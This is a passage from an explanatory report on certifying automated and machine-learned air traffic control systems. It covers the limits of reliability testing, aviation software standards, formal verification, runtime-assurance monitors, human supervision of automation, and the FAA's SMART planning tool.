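They also note that the official figure excludes software faults, which come from design rather than wear. Littlewood and Strigini reject this exemption, arguing that engineers who put numbers on the other risks should do the same for software.

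Ground systems have had similar targets. The FAA's Advanced Automation System, an air traffic control project of that period, allowed one key computer only about 3 seconds of downtime a year. ERAM's 46-minute failure in 2014 would have used up nearly 900 years of that allowance. Littlewood and Strigini add that total downtime is an imperfect measure for air traffic control, because frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than rare long ones, and some kinds of wrong output may be worse still.

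### Why testing cannot confirm it

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

If the true rate is exactly 10⁻⁹, the system has a 37 percent chance of getting through a billion hours without a failure. A clean record of that length would therefore be weak evidence. For 95 percent confidence, the test must be so long that a system failing at this rate would pass only 5 percent of the time:

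e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

One unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete the test. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in its 30 years, so the test would take 30 such fleets.

A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then repaired the fault, they would have a new program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be another long run without failures.

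The Qantas accident shows how easily a test can miss a rare fault. Investigators knew of one such event in 28 million flight hours. At that rate, a million-hour test would have had less than a 4 percent chance of producing it.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that it would take 1.1 million years on average to see one failure when testing a single unit, and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

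Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could predict the final failure rate from how it falls during debugging. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. They extended this trend, and those of five similar programs, to the required level. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The search takes so long because the faults that cause frequent failures are removed early, leaving those that rarely cause one.

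Both papers are about conventional software, but this arithmetic does not depend on how the program was made, so their conclusions apply equally to a solver and to a frozen network.

### Faster tests and second opinions

Computers can run some tests much faster than real time, which helps most with systems that make few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, as Butler and Finelli assumed, testing to their requirement would take over a million years for a flight control system with ten inputs a second, but only 16 months for a system with one input a day. Traffic flow management is much closer to the low-input end of that range than collision avoidance is.

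Small networks are faster to test in simulation because they produce an output almost instantly. A solver can take minutes on a large group of aircraft, so engineers could run far fewer cases in the same time.

However, a simulated test is only as reliable as the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and found that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but engineers then had to consider whether they could trust the test equipment and the program that marks each answer right or wrong. The simulated cases also have to resemble those in service. For example, a billion simulated hours in which every crew obeyed TCAS would not have revealed the flaw in its reversal rules.

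Another idea is to combine two programs. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. A solver and a network might have less in common than two hand-written programs, but measuring how rarely they fail together would require another impossibly long test.

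### What aviation rules require instead

Since nobody can measure such low failure rates in advance, aviation authorities look at how developers built and checked the software. DO-178C is the usual standard for software on board aircraft, and DO-278A is its counterpart for ground systems, including air traffic control. DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level C is for software whose failure would significantly reduce safety margins but would not be expected to kill anyone.

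For the more critical levels, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. They must then be able to trace every requirement to the code that meets it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. If a reviewer finds code that no requirement explains, the developers have to justify it or remove it, because it might do something nobody intended.

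Developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program their tests have exercised. Suppose a warning should sound when two aircraft are close both horizontally and vertically:

- At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program.
- At level B, they must also make each decision come out both ways, so at least one test sets off the warning and at least one doesn't.
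- At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: one with the aircraft close in both directions, one with them close only horizontally, and one with them close only vertically.

A level A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

Measuring coverage is a good way to find code that shouldn't be there, but it can't reveal missing code. Tests could have exercised every line of the British flight plan program without revealing that it had no logic for duplicate waypoint names. Tracing from the design document to the code would have been more likely to reveal the omission.

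Littlewood and Strigini criticised DO-178B, the previous version of the airborne standard. By their summary, it requires a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accepts "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage saying that the current version still gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

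A development process's record of success provides limited reassurance about its next project. If a process has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and we started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that is 90 percent.

Defenders of the standard have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same calculations. They say that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ statistically, regulators were right not to ask for it. This view has some support from the Australian investigators' finding that software-based flight controls had not generally fallen short on safety.

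Littlewood and Strigini suggest that it is more useful to treat careful development as evidence that a program may contain no faults. A faultless program has a failure rate of zero, however briefly anyone has tested it. This reasoning makes most sense for short, simple programs and is less convincing for a learned controller whose designers expect some errors and limit how many they will accept.

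### Why network weights do not fit

Xue and colleagues' small network for steering past other aircraft has about 12,000 adjustable weights. Training set all their values, and engineers can't trace any particular value to a requirement. They can trace the code that does the multiplying and adding, but that code would be the same if the weights made the network steer aircraft into each other.

Code coverage has the same weakness. Almost any input runs all of the network's multiplications and additions, so a few tests can cover every line of code but still show very little about how the network responds to other inputs.

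The standards bodies that write much of aviation's technical guidance agree that this is a gap. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from SAE International and EUROCAE, contrast source code that developers can trace to requirements with a machine-made design that they can't. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* likewise concludes that existing software practices don't address the assurance that data-driven learning requires.

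Regulators approved the ACAS X design even though it shares this problem with neural networks. No individual number in its table can be traced to a requirement, and the software that looks up the advice runs the same few lines in every encounter.

Tracing is easier for a solver, since people wrote its code. But DO-178C requires developers to establish the longest time a program could take, which can be hard for a solver because its running time can vary enormously even on the same problem.

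### Rules for machine learning in late 2026

Regulators and standards bodies are writing rules to fill the gap, but the main ones are still unfinished:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | AI that assists people or cooperates with them | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Proposed guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
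| ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised learning, with no learning in service | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | AI in aircraft and related systems | A plan, with no binding requirements |

EASA's approach, learning assurance, shifts much of the scrutiny from individual lines of code to the data and the training. EASA (2026) expects developers to control how they collect, select and label their data, to show that the data represent the conditions of use, and to test how the trained model responds to variations. Monitoring continues after the system enters service.

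Developers also have to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned part is meant to work, much like Parnas's domain of applicability. According to Stefani (2026), EASA's guidelines require applicants to show that their coverage of this domain is complete.

That is a demanding requirement even for a simple controller. Seven quantities describe an encounter in ACAS Xu. If engineers divide each into only ten ranges, they get 10 million combinations, and an example of every combination would still leave gaps inside the ranges. A bigger difficulty is that developers choose which quantities to list. If nobody thinks to include flooding, the data can cover the whole list without containing a flooded road.

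EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to the comments as of September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's June 2026 concept paper looks further ahead, to automation that works with no human user present. It also covers symbolic AI, meaning systems based on logic and written knowledge, so some hand-written planners may come under EASA's AI framework too.

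ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint European and American standard for airborne and ground systems. A committee has worked on it since 2019, and SAE members alone sent about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE then hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a new target of the end of December.

The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers, and only systems that stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than level C and the equivalent levels for ground systems. The Singapore program that copied controllers uses an eligible method, but Aziz and Wei's network doesn't, because it learned by reinforcement. EUROCAE plans to publish, by mid-2027, an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require. A system that separated aircraft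 without human supervision would probably need a level above C, whatever its training method.

Level C is close to the point where testing becomes practical. Regulators' usual limit for failures of that severity is about one in 100,000 flight hours. The same calculation gives 300,000 failure-free hours, which 34 units could complete in a year. This comparison is inexact because the standards don't convert software levels into failure rates, but it suggests that the committee has limited machine learning to uses where experience can reveal a mistake reasonably soon.

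In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* divides systems into "learned AI", which doesn't change in service, and "learning AI", which does. The FAA wants separate methods for each, because a system that keeps adapting may weaken its "original safety profile" after approval. It plans to begin with lower-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience. The roadmap describes ACAS X as using risk models "developed through machine learning", so the FAA appears to regard it as an early example.

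The roadmap covers aircraft, and a separate FAA strategy covers the agency's other uses of AI, so the roadmap doesn't settle how to assess a ground tool such as SMART. House Democrats asked about SMART's safety testing in November, according to Ryan (2026) in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. Methods for aircraft are also incomplete. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still recommends developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

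### How far proofs can reach

Formal verification offers a way round the testing problem, because one proof can cover infinitely many cases. The closest-approach formula from the worked example shows how. If p is the relative position of two aircraft and v is their relative velocity, the square of the distance between them after t minutes is

|p + vt|² = |p + vt\*|² + |v|²(t − t\*)², where t\* = −(p · v) / |v|²

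The last term is never negative, so the distance can't be smaller than it is at t\*. If a program calculates that the aircraft are at least 5 miles apart at t\*, they will stay at least 5 miles apart for as long as both keep flying straight at constant speed. This holds for every pair of positions and velocities. Writing the proof carefully also reveals that the program would try to divide by zero if both aircraft had the same speed and heading, because |v| would be zero.

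Researchers at NASA's Langley centre have proved that much more complicated conflict detection algorithms are correct. DAIDALUS, their software for keeping drones clear of other traffic, is based on algorithms whose proofs a computer has checked step by step. The proofs use exact arithmetic but the code rounds its numbers, so the researchers also compared the code's results with those of the proved version.

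A large optimisation solver would be much harder to prove correct, but engineers can check its answers instead. For a plan with 60 aircraft, a short program can apply the distance formula to all 1,770 pairs on each straight part of their routes. Some versions of SCIP can also produce a certificate that a separate program uses to confirm that no better plan exists. Engineers then need to trust only the checking programs. If a learned controller produces a plan, they can check it the same way, but Aziz and Wei's network chooses only the next change of speed.

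Tools for verifying neural networks have improved greatly since Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu prototypes, which had 300 ReLUs each. Many newer tools begin by calculating the range of values that each ReLU can receive. Suppose a ReLU receives 2x − y + 1, where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1. This value must be between 2 and 5. Because it is always positive, the ReLU never changes it, and the tool doesn't have to consider the case where the ReLU outputs zero.

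By 2022, researchers had used methods like this to prove properties of VGG-16, an image recognition network with about 138 million weights. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, has used VGG-16 as a test problem, and the 2023 competition included small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

Those sizes can mislead, because the image proofs cover very small sets of inputs. A typical proof shows that the network's label for a single photograph stays the same if the pixels change slightly. The calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so if the starting range is large, many units could fall on either side of zero, and the number of cases grows quickly. The ACAS Xu proofs covered much larger parts of the input range, but for far smaller networks.

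Engineers also have to express the property in terms of the network's inputs. This is fairly easy when the inputs are distances and speeds. For a camera image, they would need a mathematical condition that is true of exactly the pictures that contain a school bus. For a language model that gives radio instructions, they would need to define a safe instruction as a condition on text.

Small programs with a few meaningful inputs are easier to prove safe, whether they are hand-written or learned. A small network that resolves conflicts from radar positions may be easier to verify than a huge hand-written planning system, although the formula for two aircraft is easier to verify than either.

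### What a proof leaves out

Littlewood and Strigini identify two weaknesses in proofs. A proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make such mistakes much rarer. More fundamentally, a proof is about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

In other kinds of engineering, designers allow for such a mismatch with a safety margin, for example by making a beam stronger than the calculations require. Software rarely has an equivalent, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much load. AutoResolver does have one, an extra 2 miles of separation, which protects against an aircraft flying a little faster than predicted but not against a flight plan with the wrong altitude.

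A novel situation can fall outside the model. The distance formula assumes that both aircraft fly straight, so the proof no longer applies once a pilot turns to avoid a storm. Engineers can add turns to the model, as researchers did when they extended the ACAS X proofs to intruders that manoeuvre, but they have to anticipate each kind of situation they add.

A failure can also fall outside the property that was proved. Engineers might have correctly proved that ERAM's calculations would keep every route clear of the others, but the proof would not have covered memory, which the U-2's flight plan used up.

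## What can take over when the automation meets a case it cannot handle?

Tests cannot rule out very rare failures, and a proof covers only the situations in its model. Designers therefore add a backstop for the remaining cases. It may be a simple program that takes control when danger is near, or a person, and many systems have both. Either a solver or a learned controller can have a backstop.

### A simple program behind a complicated one

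*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but has been proved correct, while the other is fast but too complicated to prove correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program is wrong or late, the slow one does the job, so the user always gets a correctly sorted list.

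Control is harder because often nobody can check whether a command is right. Sha's Simplex architecture relies on an easier check of whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. An unproven controller normally runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simple, trusted fallback before the system reaches a state from which the fallback could not recover it.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, but the aircraft carries a second controller based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The 777 is supposed to stay within the conditions the second controller can handle. At NATS, by contrast, the backup ran the same software as the main system and failed on the same flight plan.

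Most of the difficulty is timing the switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything, because its brakes cannot stop it in time. If the car's speed is v and its brakes can slow it at a rate a, the switch has to happen while the distance to the wall is still at least v²/(2a).

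The same reasoning works for aircraft. Suppose two of them are flying head-on at the same level, each at 8 miles a minute, so they close at 16. The fallback is to have one of them climb 1,000 feet. The instruction and the pilot's response take 30 seconds and the climb takes 60, and in those 90 seconds the aircraft come 24 miles closer. If they must still be 5 miles apart when the climb is complete, the switch has to act before the distance between them falls below

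5 + 16 × 1.5 = 29 miles

A collision is then still 109 seconds away. If the switch waits another 15 seconds, the aircraft will be only a mile apart when the climb ends. If the monitor receives new positions every 12 seconds, the aircraft can close by 3.2 miles between updates, so it should act when they are about 32 miles apart.

The rule that trainee controllers learn about ensuring separation is similar, except that their fallback is to do nothing more.

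Simplex weakens step 5 of the argument, that solvers should do the controlling. It requires a safety proof only for the switch and the fallback, so the main controller can be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the proof, though they would still want some confidence in the new one. Sha adds that the fallback must always run on time and that faults in the main controller must not be able to corrupt it. ERAM in Los Angeles shows why this isolation matters, because one oversized calculation used up memory that other functions needed.

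### Choosing only among safe actions

A Simplex switch replaces the whole controller, while shielding removes only the unsafe actions from the controller's choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a written safety rule and a rough model of how the surroundings can behave. It treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings move and the controller responds. A computer works out in advance which states always leave the controller a safe response, whatever the surroundings do next. An action is acceptable only if it leads to one of those states.

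The shield can either give the learned controller a list of safe actions before each decision, or check the controller's choice and correct it only if it is unsafe. Either way, it can protect the system during training as well as in service. But someone has to supply the model of the surroundings, and the safety guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

*Towards AI-based Air Traffic Control* (Srivatsa, Ganti and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar planner, designed by IBM and LFV, Sweden's main air traffic control provider. When the planner predicts a conflict, it searches through changes of speed, heading and level, starting with the smallest. Once it finds a safe change, it skips larger versions of the same one. It then ranks the safe actions, at present by written preferences. The researchers suggest that a learned model could later do the ranking, using controllers' feedback. A badly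 trained model might pick an inefficient manoeuvre, but it could not pick one that the search had ruled out.

The researchers built and tested only the search and the written ranking. In 20 simulated runs of about two and a half hours each, the program predicted 469 conflicts, and aircraft lost separation eight times, six of them in the ten busier runs. The researchers blame these losses on two faults. The search sometimes fell behind the traffic, so instructions came late or not at all. It also assumed that every aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, and some climbed more slowly.

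In the head-on example, a slow climb would cause the same problem. If the aircraft climbs at 500 feet a minute, it will be only 500 feet higher when the two aircraft are 5 miles apart, and they will pass with about 650 feet between them. A learned model that only ranks the options would not help, because the list of "safe" actions would already contain an unsafe one.

### Results from the air and from simulation

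The best-known monitor in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

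Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, and then it would protect nobody. The designers therefore asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

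Air traffic control can't wait that long to switch to its fallback. A jet's own computer can start a pull-up at once, whereas the fallback in the head-on example takes 90 seconds. The longer a fallback takes, the earlier the switch has to act, and the more often it will act on a conflict that would have disappeared anyway. AutoResolver waits before acting to avoid such unnecessary maneuvers. They can also be dangerous, because an unnecessary climb can put an aircraft in the way of a third.

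A newer kind of monitor takes over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to try out new flight software. The command sent to the aircraft is a blend:

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ depends on how close the aircraft is to the point where the backup manoeuvre could no longer keep it within its limits. Far from that point, λ is almost 0 and the pilot has full control, and λ reaches 1 when the aircraft gets there.

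In 14 tests in September 2024, pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The monitor passed them all. It kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area, although the force on the pilot briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. As side effects, the monitor began to intervene well above the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor.

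These results are encouraging, but a human was flying, and Singletary runs a company that develops such systems. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The filter prevented violations after its designers tuned it.

A monitor can also interfere with a good learned controller. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones per run. A trained network controlled their speeds using satellite positions corrupted to make other drones seem further away than they were. The paper compared two remedies. Both start by estimating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty data. One then checks the network's action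 against a written safety rule and overrides it if necessary. The other gives the network the worst-case estimate as input and does not override its action.

Overriding the actions made no measurable difference, and at one setting it was worse than using no filter. Correcting the picture cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. According to Zongo and Wei, overriding didn't help because the written rule looks only one second ahead, so it kept interrupting learned manoeuvres that take many seconds to work. They leave open the possibility that a rule designed together with the network might do better, and overriding can offer a formal guarantee that correcting the picture can't.

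With the more successful remedy, near-collisions rose from 2 to 8 in 100 runs when the satellite data were accurate, because the network was avoiding dangers that weren't there. These counts are small, so chance may have contributed to the increase. If the averages hold, leaving the filter on all the time would reduce near-collisions overall only if the data were faulty in more than about a fifth of runs.

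### What a monitor cannot catch

A monitor guards only against the hazards its designers listed. In some of the X-62A tests, the jet lost speed rapidly, which can be dangerous, but the monitor had no limit on speed loss. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes most such monitors for checking for immediate dangers like collisions but not for whether the vehicle can still finish its journey. An aircraft could make a series of turns that are each safe and end up without enough fuel to reach an airport. Monitors therefore don't solve the problem of novel situations, but they do help when an unusual cause leads to a familiar danger, as when a pilot passes out and the aircraft dives.

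The monitor's sensors can fail as well. Hobbs and colleagues note that if an F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore disables itself when it detects a fault in equipment it relies on, which leaves the pilot without its protection. On Qantas flight 72, the fault went undetected. The A330's stall protection, which was in effect a monitor, took over an aircraft that was flying normally and injured more than 100 people.

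Finally, a fallback needs a safe state to put the vehicle in. A car can usually stop, although Waymo's cars blocked firefighters by doing so, and some drones can hover. An airliner has to keep moving. It can circle, as Hobbs and colleagues describe, but every aircraft in a busy sector would need its own clear airspace, and fuel eventually runs out.

Some air traffic tasks have an easier fallback. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, by De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, describes learned models that calculate how closely aircraft can follow one another to a runway. Before using a model, the developers test it separately for each aircraft type, airline, runway and range of winds. If its error rate is too high for one of these, or there is too little data to tell, the system uses a cautious estimate, such as the worst case for aircraft of that size. This only makes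 the gap between two landings slightly larger, and because such cases are rare, the airport loses little capacity.

This approach avoids a last-second switch, but it depends on the developers' list of conditions. An aircraft of a common type with an unusual fault would still get the learned estimate. The framework also doesn't include live monitoring.

Test programmes often use a person to back up the automated monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. A monitor is meant to prevent collisions, and a safety pilot watches the aircraft and can take control at any time.

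### What people did when nobody had a plan

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Within two minutes of the distress call, the controller, Patrick Harten, had stopped departures from LaGuardia, offered the crew runways there and arranged another at Teterboro in New Jersey. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, judged that the aircraft couldn't reach any of them and landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

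According to the NTSB's accident report, the checklist for losing both engines was written for a failure at high altitude, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. This kept the flight computers' stall protection working, so he could raise the nose for the landing without risking a stall. Both backstops therefore contributed to the outcome, since a person chose the river and a program guarded against a stall on the way down.

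On 11 September 2001, after hijackers flew aircraft into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the FAA's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in US airspace to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), controllers guided about 4,500 aircraft to the ground without incident.

People also coped badly at times that morning. The FAA and the military had a written procedure for hijackings, but it was designed for cases where the hijacked aircraft was easy to identify and there was time to pass requests up the chain of command. Controllers in Boston knew by 8:25 that American Airlines flight 11 had been hijacked, but the military's air defence unit did not hear of it until almost 8:38, nine minutes before the aircraft hit the North Tower. Even then, the unit heard only because the Boston controllers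 bypassed the official chain.

The hijacking procedure was incomplete in much the same way as the software requirements Leveson describes, but people could depart from it. That is why Parnas trusts people, but not computers, with rules of thumb.

Famous successes don't show how often people cope with novelty. At Überlingen, a controller working alone noticed an ordinary conflict too late. Controllers in 2001 were also separating aircraft themselves every working day, so although the order to land was new, most of the instructions they gave to carry it out were familiar.

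### How well people watch automation

Controllers who only supervise a program may miss conflicts when it fails. Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management*, had 12 fully qualified controllers handle simulated traffic with a conflict probe. When the probe was reliable, they detected conflicts faster and more accurately than they did by hand. When it was prone to missing conflicts, they detected only 25 percent of conflicts, and when it was prone to false alarms, 50 percent.

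Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured it with students in a simple flight simulation. All of them had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

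Despite these results, controllers may still be safer with the aid than without it. Suppose, for illustration, that controllers working by hand miss 2 conflicts in 100, and that a probe misses 1 in 100. If controllers catch only a quarter of what the probe misses, 0.75 conflicts in 100 get through, which is fewer than the 2 they would miss by hand. But a designer who assumed that the person and the probe fail independently would expect 0.02 in 100, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40. Littlewood and Strigini warned against making the same assumption about pairs of programs.

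People seem to do better when they do the work themselves and the automation serves as a second check. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 conflict alerts from US control centres, where controllers still separate traffic themselves. Although 45 percent of the alerts were false, the study found no sign that controllers had started ignoring the true ones or responding to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

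### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why supervising a machine is hard. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are poor at monitoring automation. Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers also installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, who may therefore be unable to tell whether it is right.

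Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because the operator does it only when something unusual is happening. But skills fade without use, and an operator who has spent years watching has had little practice. Bainbridge adds that the first generation of supervisors may do well because they learned the work by hand, but their successors will not have had that experience.

Later evidence supports part of this. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, but they had more trouble with the mental skills a controller would need most in a takeover, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing failed instruments.

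*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

### Designs that keep people able to take over

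Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual work, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously. Obvious failure matters because a good automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of the manual work recommendation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. They found that people who were briefly given a task back to do by hand were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards.

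Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, propose changing the division of work with the situation, so that AI takes over routine tasks and control shifts quickly to the controller in an emergency. On its own, this would produce the job Bainbridge warned about. Pham and colleagues seem aware of the danger, since they also want controllers to keep meaningful tasks that maintain their expertise and to have time during handovers to rebuild their picture of the traffic.

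If the controller in the head-on example needs two minutes to understand the situation before starting the 90-second fallback, the handover has to happen when the aircraft are still 61 miles apart. The automation would have to detect almost four minutes ahead that it could not handle the case. Detecting unfamiliar inputs might provide some of that warning, but a program that misses a conflict won't alert the controller to it.

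One reason to automate separation is to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, and AutoResolver's simulations went up to roughly three times normal traffic. No controller could take over that many aircraft by hand. By Sha's rule, a system should stay within the conditions its fallback can handle. If the fallback is a person, either traffic has to stay near today's levels, or the automation has to keep aircraft apart after a failure for long enough to reduce traffic to a level a controller can manage.

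## What has been proposed for air traffic control, and does the argument apply to it?

Human controllers still keep every airliner a safe distance from other aircraft, and the FAA says SMART will not change that. SMART plans hours or days ahead, and a mistake at that stage normally wastes time and fuel. Congress took up the argument about AI and air traffic control because of SMART, so the tool is a good test of how far that argument applies to a program that only gives advice.

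### What SMART does

On 22 June 2026, the FAA hired the startup Air Space Intelligence (ASI) to build two connected programs. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). ASI already sold a planning product called Flyways AI, which it claims manages more than 40 percent of US air traffic. Flying's *Get SMART* (2026) reports that ASI beat Palantir and Thales to the contract.

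The other program, Flow Management Data and Services, will become the main software at the FAA's command center, where managers balance traffic against capacity nationwide. It estimates traffic from flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions. SMART is an addition to this program. Its job, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), is to prevent congestion by coordinating schedules and routes before aircraft take off.

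SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, says in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that no FAA facility previously had the whole national picture in one place. Controllers often had to piece it together from several screens and spreadsheets.

*Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) describes a team of experts in a single office near Washington who study the data and send recommendations to the command center. The command center relays the recommendations to controllers around the country, who can accept or ignore them.

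One intended use of SMART is to show how thunderstorms will develop, so that planners can keep more airspace open. The FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms have irregular shapes and often leave gaps that aircraft could fly through safely.

### What is public about its methods

According to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, SMART uses AI to predict traffic flows and identify potential conflicts, and it updates its forecasts and recommendations throughout the day.

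The system may also contain a solver, but this is less clear. To recommend a route, it has to compare that route with alternatives, and it could do so with an optimiser, a learned program that ranks routes, or a list of standard reroutes. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told NPR that "the AI does the math, the AI does the computation", and that a human then decides, a description that fits any of these designs.

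Other basic facts are missing from these accounts:

- which forecasts come from learned models, and what data ASI trained them on
- whether the models stay frozen between releases
- whether the same inputs always produce the same recommendation
- how often the forecasts are wrong, and how often people reject the advice
- what the tool does when some of its data streams fail

The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. He may have meant that it is not a chatbot, but the phrase doesn't show what method SMART uses. House Democrats have worried that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact, is mainly a fault of language models. The FAA's descriptions don't mention a language model,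 but they don't rule one out.

Nobody outside the project can therefore say whether SMART is a solver, a learned system or, as seems most likely, a mixture. Both critics who call it an unpredictable learned controller and people who defend it as ordinary mathematics are guessing.

### What the first 180 flights show

SMART went into use in the Washington area on 21 September. By 10 November, according to the FAA, planners had rerouted 180 flights with the tool's help. On average, each reroute saved 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. That route is far from Washington, so the trial apparently affected traffic well beyond the region.

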